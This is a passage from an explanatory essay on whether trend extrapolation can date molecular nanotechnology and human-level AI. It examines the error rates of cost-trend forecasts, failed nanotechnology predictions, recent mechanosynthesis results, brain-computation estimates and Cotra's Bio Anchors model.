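| Milk | 0.02 | 0.02 | 78 | 8 years | 12 years |
| Solar modules | 0.12 | 0.15 | 41 | 9 years | 15 years |

Computer memory improves more than 20 times as fast as milk production, yet the date errors are nearly the same.

At long horizons, real progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Farmer and Lafond could not rule out chance for horizons up to 11 years, but they found some evidence of bias beyond that. This evidence comes from few technologies, so it does not justify a precise correction. If the bias is real, dates from long extrapolations will tend to be too early.

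### What does the error formula leave out?

The formula has no term for a lasting change in the rate of improvement. Some of the series contain such changes, and Farmer and Lafond note that the measured errors include their effects. But an error allowance based on the average technology is too small for a technology whose trend ends and too large for one whose trend continues.

The threshold may also be wrong, and this separate error can easily be the largest. With the two-year doubling time of the example above, a thousandfold error in the threshold moves the date by about 20 years, more than twice the 8.5 years from noise. Collecting more cost data would not reveal the threshold error.

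Finally, the measured quantity may not track the technology in question. A forecaster could predict the price of computer memory perfectly for 40 years without learning when a machine will be able to do most human work. Every series in these tests follows a product that manufacturers were already selling, so the tests show how well a trend predicts the price of something that exists. Predicting when something will first exist is harder, and Wright's law does not apply until someone has made the first unit.

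### Do the databases favour trends that lasted?

Nagy and colleagues included every series they could find with at least ten years of cost and production data and no gaps, so a product that failed after five years could not qualify. Lafond and colleagues took most of their series from published work on experience curves, as Wright's law is called in business and engineering. They warn of a "strong sample bias". Researchers are more likely to publish a curve for a product whose cost fell.

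Farmer and Lafond's sample may also exclude trends that later reversed. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, maize and cane sugar. That is reasonable in a study of improving technologies, but they applied the significance test to each complete series, including the years that the back-test would then forecast. If a cost fell for ten years and rose for the next ten, the overall trend would be flat, the series would be dropped, and the back-test would omit the kind of forecast that fails worst. A forecaster at the ten-year mark could not have known to leave it out.

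The sample is also narrow. Of the 53 technologies that remained, 39 are chemicals and metals. Many of the chemical series come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so they end before the 1973 oil shock raised the price of the industry's raw materials. Farmer and Lafond repeated their test 10,000 times, each time discarding a random half of the technologies, and the pattern of errors stayed the same. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few series, but every random half comes from the same biased collection. The published error sizes are best read as typical of technologies that kept improving.

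### Trends that slowed or stopped

Energy costs have followed very different long-term paths. The cost of building coal-fired power plants fell for much of the twentieth century, but Farmer and Lafond cite research that found a reversal around 1980. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Nuclear power and solar cells both came into use in the late 1950s. Since then, the cost of nuclear electricity has risen two- or threefold in the United States, while the price of solar modules had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 by 2013. No one could have predicted this difference in 1960 knowing only that both technologies were new and promising.

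Processor clock speed is a closer parallel to the trends behind AI forecasts. Intel's processors for personal computers went from 5 megahertz in 1978 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every 2.7 years. The same rate would have given about 625 gigahertz by 2024, when the fastest chips reached only about 6. Until the early 2000s, engineers could lower the voltage as they shrank the transistors, which limited the heat. When that stopped working, faster chips would have overheated, so manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead. A forecaster who measured computing progress by clock speed would have been wrong by a factor of about 100, while one who used computation per dollar would have done well, because it continued to improve.

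Airliners, by contrast, stopped getting faster because more speed was not worth its cost to buyers. Cruising speed roughly tripled between the DC-3 of the 1930s and the Boeing 707 of 1958, and today's jets fly at about the same speed as the 707. Faster flight was physically possible, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it burned a great deal of fuel, its noise restricted where it could fly, and few people would pay the fares. A trend can end this way while further progress is still possible, and past speeds don't show when that will happen.

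Moore's law in its original form lasted much longer, in part because the industry planned for it. From the 1990s to 2016, chip companies published joint roadmaps that set out the transistor sizes they expected in future years and the problems engineers would have to solve first. Makers of lenses, chemicals and machine tools could then have their products ready on time, and no chip company wanted to fall behind a schedule its rivals were following. The forecast served partly as a target, and meeting it was expensive, with research effort rising eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The long record of Moore's law is therefore evidence of what an industry can achieve when sales from each step fund the next, but it is weaker evidence for trends that lack such a market.

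### Twenty-year tests and forty-year forecasts

Few of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's back-tests have enough data to test long forecasts. Farmer and Lafond needed six years of data before their first forecast, so testing a 20-year forecast took a series of at least 26 years, which nine of their 53 technologies have. They also ran the test without limiting forecasts to 20 years, with horizons of up to 73 years, and report that the results hardly changed. But every forecast beyond 34 years comes from a single 79-year series on American milk, because the next-longest series cover only 40 years. Only the milk series is long enough to test a horizon like Kurzweil's 40 years for 2045, or the 37 or 38 years between Müller and Bostrom's survey and 2050.

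Computing provides some further evidence that trends can last a long time. Computation per dollar doubled about every 1.7 years both in Nordhaus's average for 1940 to 2002 and in Epoch AI's measurements for 2023 to 2025. The two series count computation differently, but extending the old rate as a plain exponential would have given the right growth rate two decades later.

A forecaster starting in 2026 has an easier task, since 2045 is 19 years away and 2050 is 24. These horizons are at or slightly beyond the longest that the cost data can test. Some newer work uses longer records, but they track how widely people use a technology instead of what it costs. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) compiled 120 histories of technology growth, some from earlier centuries. He confirms that the standard ways of fitting an S-curve put the ceiling too low, even when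 the data cover 30% of the curve. His own method corrects for this by using patterns common to many technologies, and in back-tests the outcomes fell inside its stated ranges about as often as they should. He selected technologies that had completed their S-curves, so those that failed early are missing here too.

The forecast ranges that pass this test are wide. For solar power in 2050, Wagenvoort's median forecast is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, with a 90% range from 13,000 to 470,000. The top of that range is 36 times the bottom, even though companies already sell solar technology in large quantities and anyone can measure its output.

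## Is there a trend that leads to molecular nanotechnology?

MNT has no output whose growth forecasters could measure, because nobody has built a machine that makes useful products by mechanosynthesis. To estimate a date, forecasters have therefore used trends from neighbouring fields, chiefly the shrinking of machined parts and electronic components. Two of the three trends below have since reached the scale of single atoms at about the expected time, but this did not produce MNT.

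### Machining, memory and transistors

The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974. As MIT Technology Review explains, he used it for machining with tolerances of a micrometre or less. In 1983 he plotted the accuracy of the best machining methods over the twentieth century. They were by then accurate to about 10 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and his curve reached about 1 nanometre in 2000. At the same pace, the error would shrink to 0.3 nanometres, roughly the spacing between atoms in a solid, around 2010. The forecast was about right. Opticians now polish the mirrors in the most advanced chip-making machines until their average deviation from the intended shape is smaller than an atom.

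In 1988 Robert Keyes, a physicist at IBM, plotted how many atoms a device needs to store one bit of information. The number had been falling exponentially for decades, and extrapolating the trend gave one atom per bit in about 2020. IBM researchers reached that level about three years early, in 2017, when they stored a bit in the magnetism of a single holmium atom. But they needed a scanning tunnelling microscope and temperatures near absolute zero. Commercial hard disks still used around 100,000 atoms per bit, which would have to halve almost 17 times to reach one.

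*Nanocomputers*, a student report from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in the late 1990s, describes how the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, extrapolated that computers with nanometre-scale parts would go on sale between 2010 and 2020. The smallest features on a chip then measured about 250 nanometres, and the report gives Moore's law as a halving of feature size every 18 months. Getting from 250 nanometres to 1 takes eight halvings, or 12 years, which gives a date of about 2010, but transistors have taken longer to shrink that far.

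But Moore's law is about the *number* of transistors on a chip. Fitting twice as many into the same area requires making each only about 30% narrower. If the number doubles every two years, the width halves every four, and the same calculation gives about 2030. Mixing up number and width makes the date about 20 years earlier.

Actual progress was slower still. Manufacturers sell chips from processes called "3 nm" and "2 nm", but these names no longer refer to any real dimension, and the narrowest wires on such chips are roughly 12 nanometres wide. Feature size has therefore halved about every six years since 1998. At that rate, it would reach 1 nanometre around 2047. This is close to the 2045 date quoted for MNT, but only by coincidence, and making wires that narrow is not the same as building an assembler. The student report was also too pessimistic on one point, citing research that predicted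 transistors would stop working below 100 nanometres, a size that chip makers passed in the early 2000s.

Drexler himself used the same trend. According to Elon University's database of old predictions, he told *Wired* in 1993 that trends in miniaturization pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", when devices would shrink to molecular size and a million 1993 supercomputers would fit in a pocket. A good phone in 2015 matched perhaps a few of the fastest computers of 1993. A million of those computers would have outperformed the fastest computer in the world in 2015.

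### Why size and accuracy are the wrong measures

Improving polishing and chip making gives smaller and smoother products, but it doesn't give anyone a way to choose which atom bonds to which. A polisher removes material until a mirror's surface has the right shape on average, and doesn't choose where any particular atom sits. Chip makers print a pattern with light, then etch away or deposit material in bulk. Two transistors of the same design contain different numbers of atoms in different places, and both work.

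The single-atom memory comes closer because each atom had a known place, but the atoms were only resting on a surface. Building a solid object requires forming strong bonds in three dimensions, in an order that keeps each new site within reach of the tool.

Molecular nanotechnology depends as much on speed and scale as on precision. A 2015 review by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, lists the capabilities that Drexler proposed in *Nanosystems*. They include positioning reactive molecules to about 0.1 nanometres, performing more than a million operations per second in each device, and assembling a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours).

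A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation adds one atom, a single device working at a million operations per second would take 1.6 trillion years to assemble a kilogram. Finishing within 10,000 seconds would require about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at once. Larger building blocks would reduce that number, but there would still be too many devices for people to build one at a time, so the devices would have to make more devices.

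Forecasting MNT from measurements would therefore require tracking the error rate, the speed, the range of possible reactions and the number of tools working in parallel, as well as precision. Progress in one of these may be of little use without the others. A date extrapolated from transistor size doesn't account for any of them.

### How earlier dates turned out

Many people have predicted a date for MNT anyway. The blog post *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022) reports that Drexler expected assemblers within 30 years in *Engines of Creation*. In 1995 *Wired* asked five researchers when the first molecular assembler would appear, and their answers ranged from 2000 to 2025 and averaged 2011.

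The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a group that urged governments to prepare for MNT, gave some of the most confident dates. *Predicting the Future* (Treder, 2006) stated CRN's view that molecular manufacturing was "likely by 2015, and almost certainly by 2020". *CRN at Five Years Old*, published about two years afterwards by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), gives dates five years later than those.

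| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler | Assemblers | By about 2016 |
| 1993 | Drexler | Molecular-size computing devices | Around 2015 |
| 1995 | Five researchers in *Wired* | First assembler | 2000 to 2025 |
| 2003 | Chris Phoenix, CRN | Molecular manufacturing | By 2033, perhaps 2013 |
| 2003 | Kurzweil | Molecular assembly | By the 2020s |
| 2006 | CRN | Molecular manufacturing | Likely by 2015, almost certainly by 2020 |
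| About 2008 | CRN | Molecular manufacturing | Likely by 2015–2020, almost certainly by 2020–2025 |
| About 2008 | J. Storrs Hall | Nanotechnology that builds its own machinery | The 2020s |

From 1986 to 2006 the favourite predicted year stayed close to 2015, so the expected wait shrank from 30 years to nine, unlike the wait for technologies that people joke are always 20 years away. CRN then began to move its dates later. IEET's article described this as encouraging, because mainstream scientists had meanwhile moved from "never" to "perhaps around 2030 or so", which narrowed the gap. But two forecasts can converge without either being right, and even CRN's later deadline has now passed.

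Some forecasters predicted something easier than molecular manufacturing. Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future* expected "molecular nanosystems" after 2015–2020, meaning networks in which molecules act as separate devices, much as proteins do in a cell. A designed molecular device could count as an early step towards that even if it couldn't manufacture anything.

*Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* argues that Drexler wrongly assumed at least one government could still run a project like the Manhattan Project. Private investors had little reason to fund the research because it might take 10 to 20 years, and the first customers would use their assemblers to build better ones and compete with the seller. This plausibly explains why so little money went into the field, but it doesn't establish that more money would have been enough.

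In Open Philanthropy's review, Drexler and Phoenix suggested that MNT might take less than a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Their forecast is hard to refute because nobody has made that investment. The other three researchers Open Philanthropy interviewed thought MNT was further away. CRN's unconditional forecast of "almost certainly by 2020" was wrong.

Phoenix, CRN's director of research, gave two different answers. Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) quotes him as having "very little doubt" that MNT would come within three decades, and says it could come in as little as ten years. He also wrote an essay arguing that nobody can give a sensible timeline for an assembler. Foresight Institute's *Ten-Year Assembler Timeline and Weather Forecast* summarizes the essay, and its title likens such a timeline to forecasting the weather ten years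 ahead. He could consistently hold both views, but his essay seems to me the better guide, because it is hard to see what would justify the 30-year estimate without a list of the remaining steps and how long each will take.

The dates in the table's two remaining forecasts have not quite passed. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, gave the 2020s for molecular assembly, and did so again in his book. Hall, in *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, expected "the loop to close" in AI in the next decade and in nanotechnology in the one after. He meant software that learns new skills without programmers adding them, and machinery that can build more of its own kind. His order has held up better than most of the dates in the table, since AI has clearly moved first. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring*, a later article about his ideas, again gives "a decade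 or two", given proper urgency.

### What laboratories could build in 2025 and 2026

Researchers approach molecular nanotechnology by two routes. On the "hard" route they use scanning probe microscopes, which can image and move single atoms. On the "soft" route they design proteins or strands of DNA that fold into useful shapes by themselves and could serve as the first machine parts.

The hard route started slowly. IBM researchers spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms in 1989, but for decades afterwards most such work consisted of sliding atoms around on a surface. In the 2000s the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a collaboration that aimed for commercial nanofactories by 2030. Its one experimental team began work on diamond in 2008 and abandoned the material after ten months, having produced only a few blurred images of the surface.

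Freitas and Merkle have now co-written several preprints from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that works on silicon. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves one sharp tip over a flat surface. In the inverted version, tall molecules stand on a flat silicon surface while a silicon chip with a broad, flat end moves above them. Building takes place on the end of the chip, where each molecule can image the surface and add or remove atoms.

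Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the method to put down pairs of carbon atoms, working at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Each placement goes as follows:

1. The building site starts with a coating of hydrogen. A voltage pulse removes two hydrogen atoms and leaves two reactive spots.
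2. Away from the site, the researchers remove the iodine atom that caps a tool molecule. This exposes its pair of carbon atoms.
3. They line up the tool with the two spots, switch off the voltage and bring the surfaces together, going 0.05 nanometres deeper on each try, until the carbon bonds to the silicon.
4. As they pull the surfaces apart, the bond between the carbon pair and the tool breaks. The pair stays behind and settles across the two spots.

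Placing the first pair of carbon atoms worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%, and placing a second pair beside it worked in 71 of 73. Attaching a new pair to one already in place, which makes a chain of four atoms, worked in 45 of 49 attempts, and repeating this on the neighbouring pair worked in 27 of 32. Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the eight-atom pattern without a mistake. The largest pattern, an X, contains 18 carbon atoms.

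These are impressive rates for single-molecule chemistry, but manufacturing needs far better ones. A process would need a failure rate below about one in 1.4 million per step to have an even chance of completing a million steps without correction.

Blue, Morin and colleagues also removed atoms (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026). On bare silicon, their original tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then built a tool for removal by shortening the original's legs and replacing a germanium atom with a carbon atom, which holds the carbon pair more tightly. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 kelvin, a temperature that liquid nitrogen can provide. With this many attempts, the true failure rate could still be about 2%. The researchers then made structures by removing about ten silicon atoms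 in sequence, and could pick up a stray atom that a previous step had left on the surface.

All these results come from the company itself, but they make the older complaint that nobody could place even a few carbon atoms by mechanical force out of date. They also affect the choice of measure, because Blue and colleagues position their tools to within 0.1 nanometres, which already meets Drexler's target for precision. If accuracy were the threshold for MNT, MNT would already have arrived.

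No established data series shows how fast the number of atoms in the largest structure doubles, so this measure doesn't give a date either. Going from 18 atoms to a kilogram of carbon takes about 81 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take until about 2107. Getting there by 2045 would require a doubling about every three months. There is also little reason to expect steady growth, because output would rise sharply once the tools could build more tools.

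The soft route has more people and money behind it. Researchers can now use AI to design proteins that fold as intended, and in 2025 they reported new enzymes that carry out multi-step reactions. Others fold DNA into boxes, hinges and, since 2022, a small rotary motor. Yet neither route offers a systematic way to combine such parts into larger and more complex machines.

### Does the feasibility dispute affect the date?

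Exponential trends can't date molecular nanotechnology if chemistry makes it impossible, as Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in 2001. He said that an assembler's "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to work in such a small space and too sticky to release the atom they were holding. He and Drexler debated this in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), published in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, only machines that position reactive molecules so that they bond through ordinary chemical reactions.

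The work in Ottawa makes the stickiness problem measurable for one reaction. Blue and colleagues calculated that the carbon pair's bond to the tool and its new bond to the silicon are almost equally strong, at 5.21 and 5.18 electronvolts, so either could break first. The tool released its carbon about half the time on bare silicon and 93% of the time on the site that Cowie and colleagues had prepared. Careful design can therefore overcome stickiness in this case, but a general assembler would need many reactions, each with its own tool and failure rate.

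In 2006 the US National Academies reviewed Drexler's proposals at the request of Congress. According to Open Philanthropy, the reviewers identified no specific flaws in his calculations but did not treat them as a reliable basis for prediction. They concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency his proposed systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments to find out.

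This conclusion matters more for predicting a date than the argument about fingers. The 2006 review implies that nobody knows how well the finished system could perform, so a forecaster has no firm threshold to extrapolate to.

Most of the researchers Open Philanthropy interviewed found some form of MNT plausible in principle, but they disagreed about which. Philip Moriarty, the physicist who had led the diamond experiments, thought it would work only with a limited range of materials. Richard Jones, another physicist, doubted that anyone could use soft biological machinery to build hard machinery. A forecaster who accepts both objections might still predict a date for some useful product of atomically precise chemistry, but that product would not be the table-top factory Kurzweil had in mind.

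### Snodin's estimates

Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, gave numerical estimates for these questions after about nine months of work. (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good.) He defines "advanced nanotechnology" as nanoscale machinery that can assemble a wide range of products at $1,000 per kilogram or less and make its own weight in products within three days. The machinery need not follow Drexler's design.

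Snodin gives a 20–70% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, even for a very advanced civilization. He gives 5–25% for a version close to Drexler's design. If advanced nanotechnology is feasible, his median estimate for its arrival is 2110. He puts the overall chance that it arrives by 2040 at 4–5%, allowing for the possibility that it can't be done. He calls these numbers "very made up and not stable".

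Without the condition, the chance by 2110 is 10% to 35%, and the unconditional median, if one exists, would be well after 2110. If we assume a 50% chance that molecular nanotechnology is feasible, a straight line between his figures for 2040 and 2110 gives about a 6% chance by 2045.

He also cites Hanson, who guessed in 2013 that something similar was 100 to 300 years away, or between 2113 and 2313. The early end of that range is close to Snodin's median.

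Snodin expects a long wait mostly because of the pace so far. He guesses that researchers have come perhaps 10% of the way in 35 years. At a steady pace, the other 90% would take 315 years, but if total progress doubles at regular intervals, only 3.3 doublings remain. The table gives the finishing dates, counting from 2022, for this and other guesses about the progress so far.

| Share covered by 2022 | Steady progress | Doubling every 20 years | Doubling every 10 years |
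|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2687 | 2108 | 2065 |
| 10% | 2337 | 2088 | 2055 |
| 20% | 2162 | 2068 | 2045 |

Only the 10% figure comes from Snodin, and it is a guess. The dates in the 10% row span 282 years, and his remark about the last 35 years doesn't help us choose among the three curves. We can get 2045 by assuming that researchers had covered 20% of the distance and that progress doubles every ten years, but nobody has measured either number, and "20% of the way" has no clear meaning when the remaining steps are unknown.

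Snodin wrote before the results from Ottawa. He thought scanning probes were a less promising route than proteins, partly because they had improved so little since 1989, but he named fast progress with them as perhaps the most likely way for MNT to turn out easier than it looked. The 2026 preprints should therefore raise his estimate for 2040 somewhat. It is unclear by how much, because he expected a long and conspicuous period of development, involving many companies and laboratories, before the technology arrived. He estimated well-directed funding at only $10–100 million a year.

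### How the date depends on AI

Most of Snodin's 4–5% comes from AI. He gives only 1–2% to advanced nanotechnology arriving by 2040 without "transformative AI" first, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. For nanotechnology that comes after such AI, he multiplies three guesses:

- a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040
- a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible
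- a 40% chance that it arrives between transformative AI and 2040, if both of the above hold

The product is 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 3%.

The 16% dates from 2022, and many people would now put it higher. With a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, the product rises to 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, would get about 4%. Someone who is sure of transformative AI by 2040 would get 20%. (AGI and transformative AI are not the same thing, so the comparison is loose.)

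The 40% should change too, because it covers the time between transformative AI and 2040, which is 12 years if the AI comes in 2028 and two years if it comes in 2038. Someone who expects AI soon should therefore raise both numbers. But even someone certain about AI could not get a result above 50% without also considering the technology more likely to be feasible, and better AI forecasts are not evidence about whether the chemistry works.

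Linking the dates this way also means that a 2045 forecast for MNT adds little support to a forecast of AI at about the same time, because if AI comes late, MNT probably will too.

In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that AI has already removed the main obstacle. In 1981 he proposed protein design as the first step towards molecular machinery. Protein design proved very difficult, and by his account progress was disappointing for 40 years. It became practical with programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and newer ones that generate designs. He expects design to be the bottleneck in later stages too, so the pace of progress would depend on AI.

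Drexler gives no date and says that the chain of developments "remains long". He expects several more generations of materials and devices after protein engineering. His argument is strong for the first step, where evidence already exists, but weaker for the rest. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over decades, and nothing comparable exists for mechanosynthesis.

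A commenter on Snodin's post makes a similar objection. He doesn't expect machine learning to help much, because the structures are very unlike those in existing data and because accurate physical simulation is hard for any computer. He writes that it is already difficult to simulate motion for longer than a few trillionths of a second. He adds that some of the best real bearings, made from carbon nanotubes, seem to have far more friction than Drexler calculated. He puts the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 below one in 10,000.

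Snodin answered that such confidence is hard to justify, since people's firmest assumptions often fail in extreme cases. The main way he saw to an early date was AI that falls short of transformative but still speeds up research a great deal. AI has advanced a long way since that exchange, which supports him on this point. But laboratory work may still limit the pace, because faster design does not remove the need to prepare clean surfaces, wait for instruments and find out why the last experiment failed.

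Another commenter, who had worked at a start-up in the field, thought that an organization as capable as the Apollo programme could probably develop MNT in under ten years for about a billion dollars, but he saw no sign that anyone would pay for it.

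## Does growth in computing power give a date for human-level AI?

Brains and computers both process information, so a forecaster of human-level AI can estimate how much computation a brain performs and extend the growth of computing power to the date when computers match it. Forecasters of MNT have no comparable measure. Hardware has mostly kept pace with such forecasts, but estimates of the brain's computation are much less certain, and nobody yet knows whether enough computation would by itself lead to human-level AI.

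### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec came to this question after finding, in the early 1970s, that a mainframe was far too slow for even simple vision in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

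For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated how fast a computer would have to be. He started with the retina, because vision programs already did part of its job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, sets out a later version of the calculation:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second.
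2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100, or 10⁹, instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴.

Moravec's 1988 estimate was 10¹³ because he had scaled up by the number of neurons. He switched to scaling by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. At the 1.7-year doubling time that Epoch AI measured for AI chips, the choice of method alone moves the date by almost six years.

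Moravec then extrapolated the falling cost of computing. *Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do the same by 2030. The first forecast came true early. By 2004, Virginia Tech had built a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers that passed 10¹³ for about $6 million. The second seems to have come true early too. By Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 worth of AI chips performed about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ simple operations per second at the end of 2025. Even if the figure for a complete computer were ten times lower, it would still exceed 10¹³.

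It is less clear when Moravec expected human-level AI. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives his date as 2010. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls this a misreading, because 2010 was the date for the supercomputer. He thinks Moravec expected AI to transform the world between 2010 and 2030. Another reader points to the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" in Moravec's book, which would mean 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo checked the passage and took that to be a hardware forecast too. He found that Moravec seems to have expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038.

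Moravec later separated the date for sufficient hardware more clearly from the date for human-level AI. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to have the required computing power in the 2020s. About a year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots capable of 10¹⁴ instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

If 2010 was his date for AI, the forecast clearly failed, but that reading is probably unfair to him. He argued that AI improves as faster machines reach ordinary researchers, who could not use a $6 million cluster for their robots. Still, 22 years after that cluster passed his original threshold, no AI system can do all the work people can do. So even an accurate date for the hardware can be decades too early for human-level AI.

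### How much computation does a brain perform?

Later research has not narrowed the threshold much. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy and compared four methods. The first estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The second, which Moravec used, scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate. The third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to calculate an upper limit on the computation. The fourth starts from how much information the brain's parts exchange.

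Carlsmith gave most weight to the first method, which suggests that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second would be enough. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. The next table applies the date formula to these figures, starting from the computing power $1,000 bought at the end of 2025 and assuming it doubles every 1.7 years.

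| Operations per second | Source of the estimate | Year $1,000 buys them |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Moravec in 1988; bottom of Carlsmith's range | 2019 |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec in 1998 | 2025 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | 2030 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil | 2036 |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of Carlsmith's range | 2042 |
| 10²¹ | Carlsmith's unlikely extreme | 2064 |

Carlsmith's main range covers four orders of magnitude, or 13.3 doublings, which take 23 years. The choice of a $1,000 budget matters even more, because a budget a million times larger brings the date forward by about 34 years, and nothing about the brain determines the right budget. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could already perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in 2020, more than the top of Carlsmith's range.

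These figures also assume that someone has the right software. Carlsmith warns that creating it may be very hard, and that a computer would also need enough memory and fast enough connections. Modern AI systems acquire their abilities through training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. One image-recognition network he cites needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Forecasters therefore have to estimate when someone could afford to train a human-level system, which may be long after a computer can run one.

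### Cotra's Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used training computation as the threshold in a draft report known as "Bio Anchors". She asked when a project could afford to train a single model that, run in many copies, would amount to transformative AI. Transformative AI is a different standard from human-level AI, although she expected such a model to do almost everything a remote worker can.

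The first step is to estimate how many operations the training would take with 2020 methods. Cotra used six estimates, or anchors. A summary by Epoch AI gives their medians and the weight she put on each.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
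| Genome | A network has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

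The remaining 10% is for the possibility that all six are far too low.

The lifetime anchor counts the operations a brain performs in 32 years, or about a billion seconds. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform 10²⁴ in that time. Cotra set her median much higher because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because a very low threshold would imply that AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had been close to transforming the world. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

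The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight. In simplified form, they calculate

training computation = F · H · N.

Here F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to process what a person takes in during one second (three or four words, for a reader). N is the number of examples the model needs, which grows with the model's size. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This can be measured at once for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that runs a company. H differs from METR's time horizon, which describes a finished model. Cotra considered H her largest source of uncertainty, since it could be anything from one subjective second to a billion.

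The second step is to estimate when someone could afford the training. Cotra projected three trends:

- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.
- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the largest economy.

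Multiplying the three gives the growth of *effective* computation, which counts an improvement in algorithms as if it were extra hardware. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, the combined growth is about 2.5-fold a year, or one order of magnitude every 2.6 years.

The last step compares the two by estimating, for each year, the probability that the affordable computation exceeds the requirement. That probability was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

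A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. The medium-horizon anchor is 11.5 orders of magnitude higher, and growth at 2.6 years per order of magnitude would take about 29 years to reach it. The elaborate probability distribution may have made the forecast look more secure than it was, because the median depends mostly on one growth rate and the middle anchor.

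In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, mainly because she had lowered the threshold. She now thought AI that automated most AI research would be enough, because it could then quickly develop systems able to automate the rest of science.

### How the growth rates turned out

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares the report's inputs with Epoch AI's later data. It finds that effective computation has grown 10.7-fold a year, because each year training computation grew 3.6-fold and better algorithms tripled what each operation could achieve.

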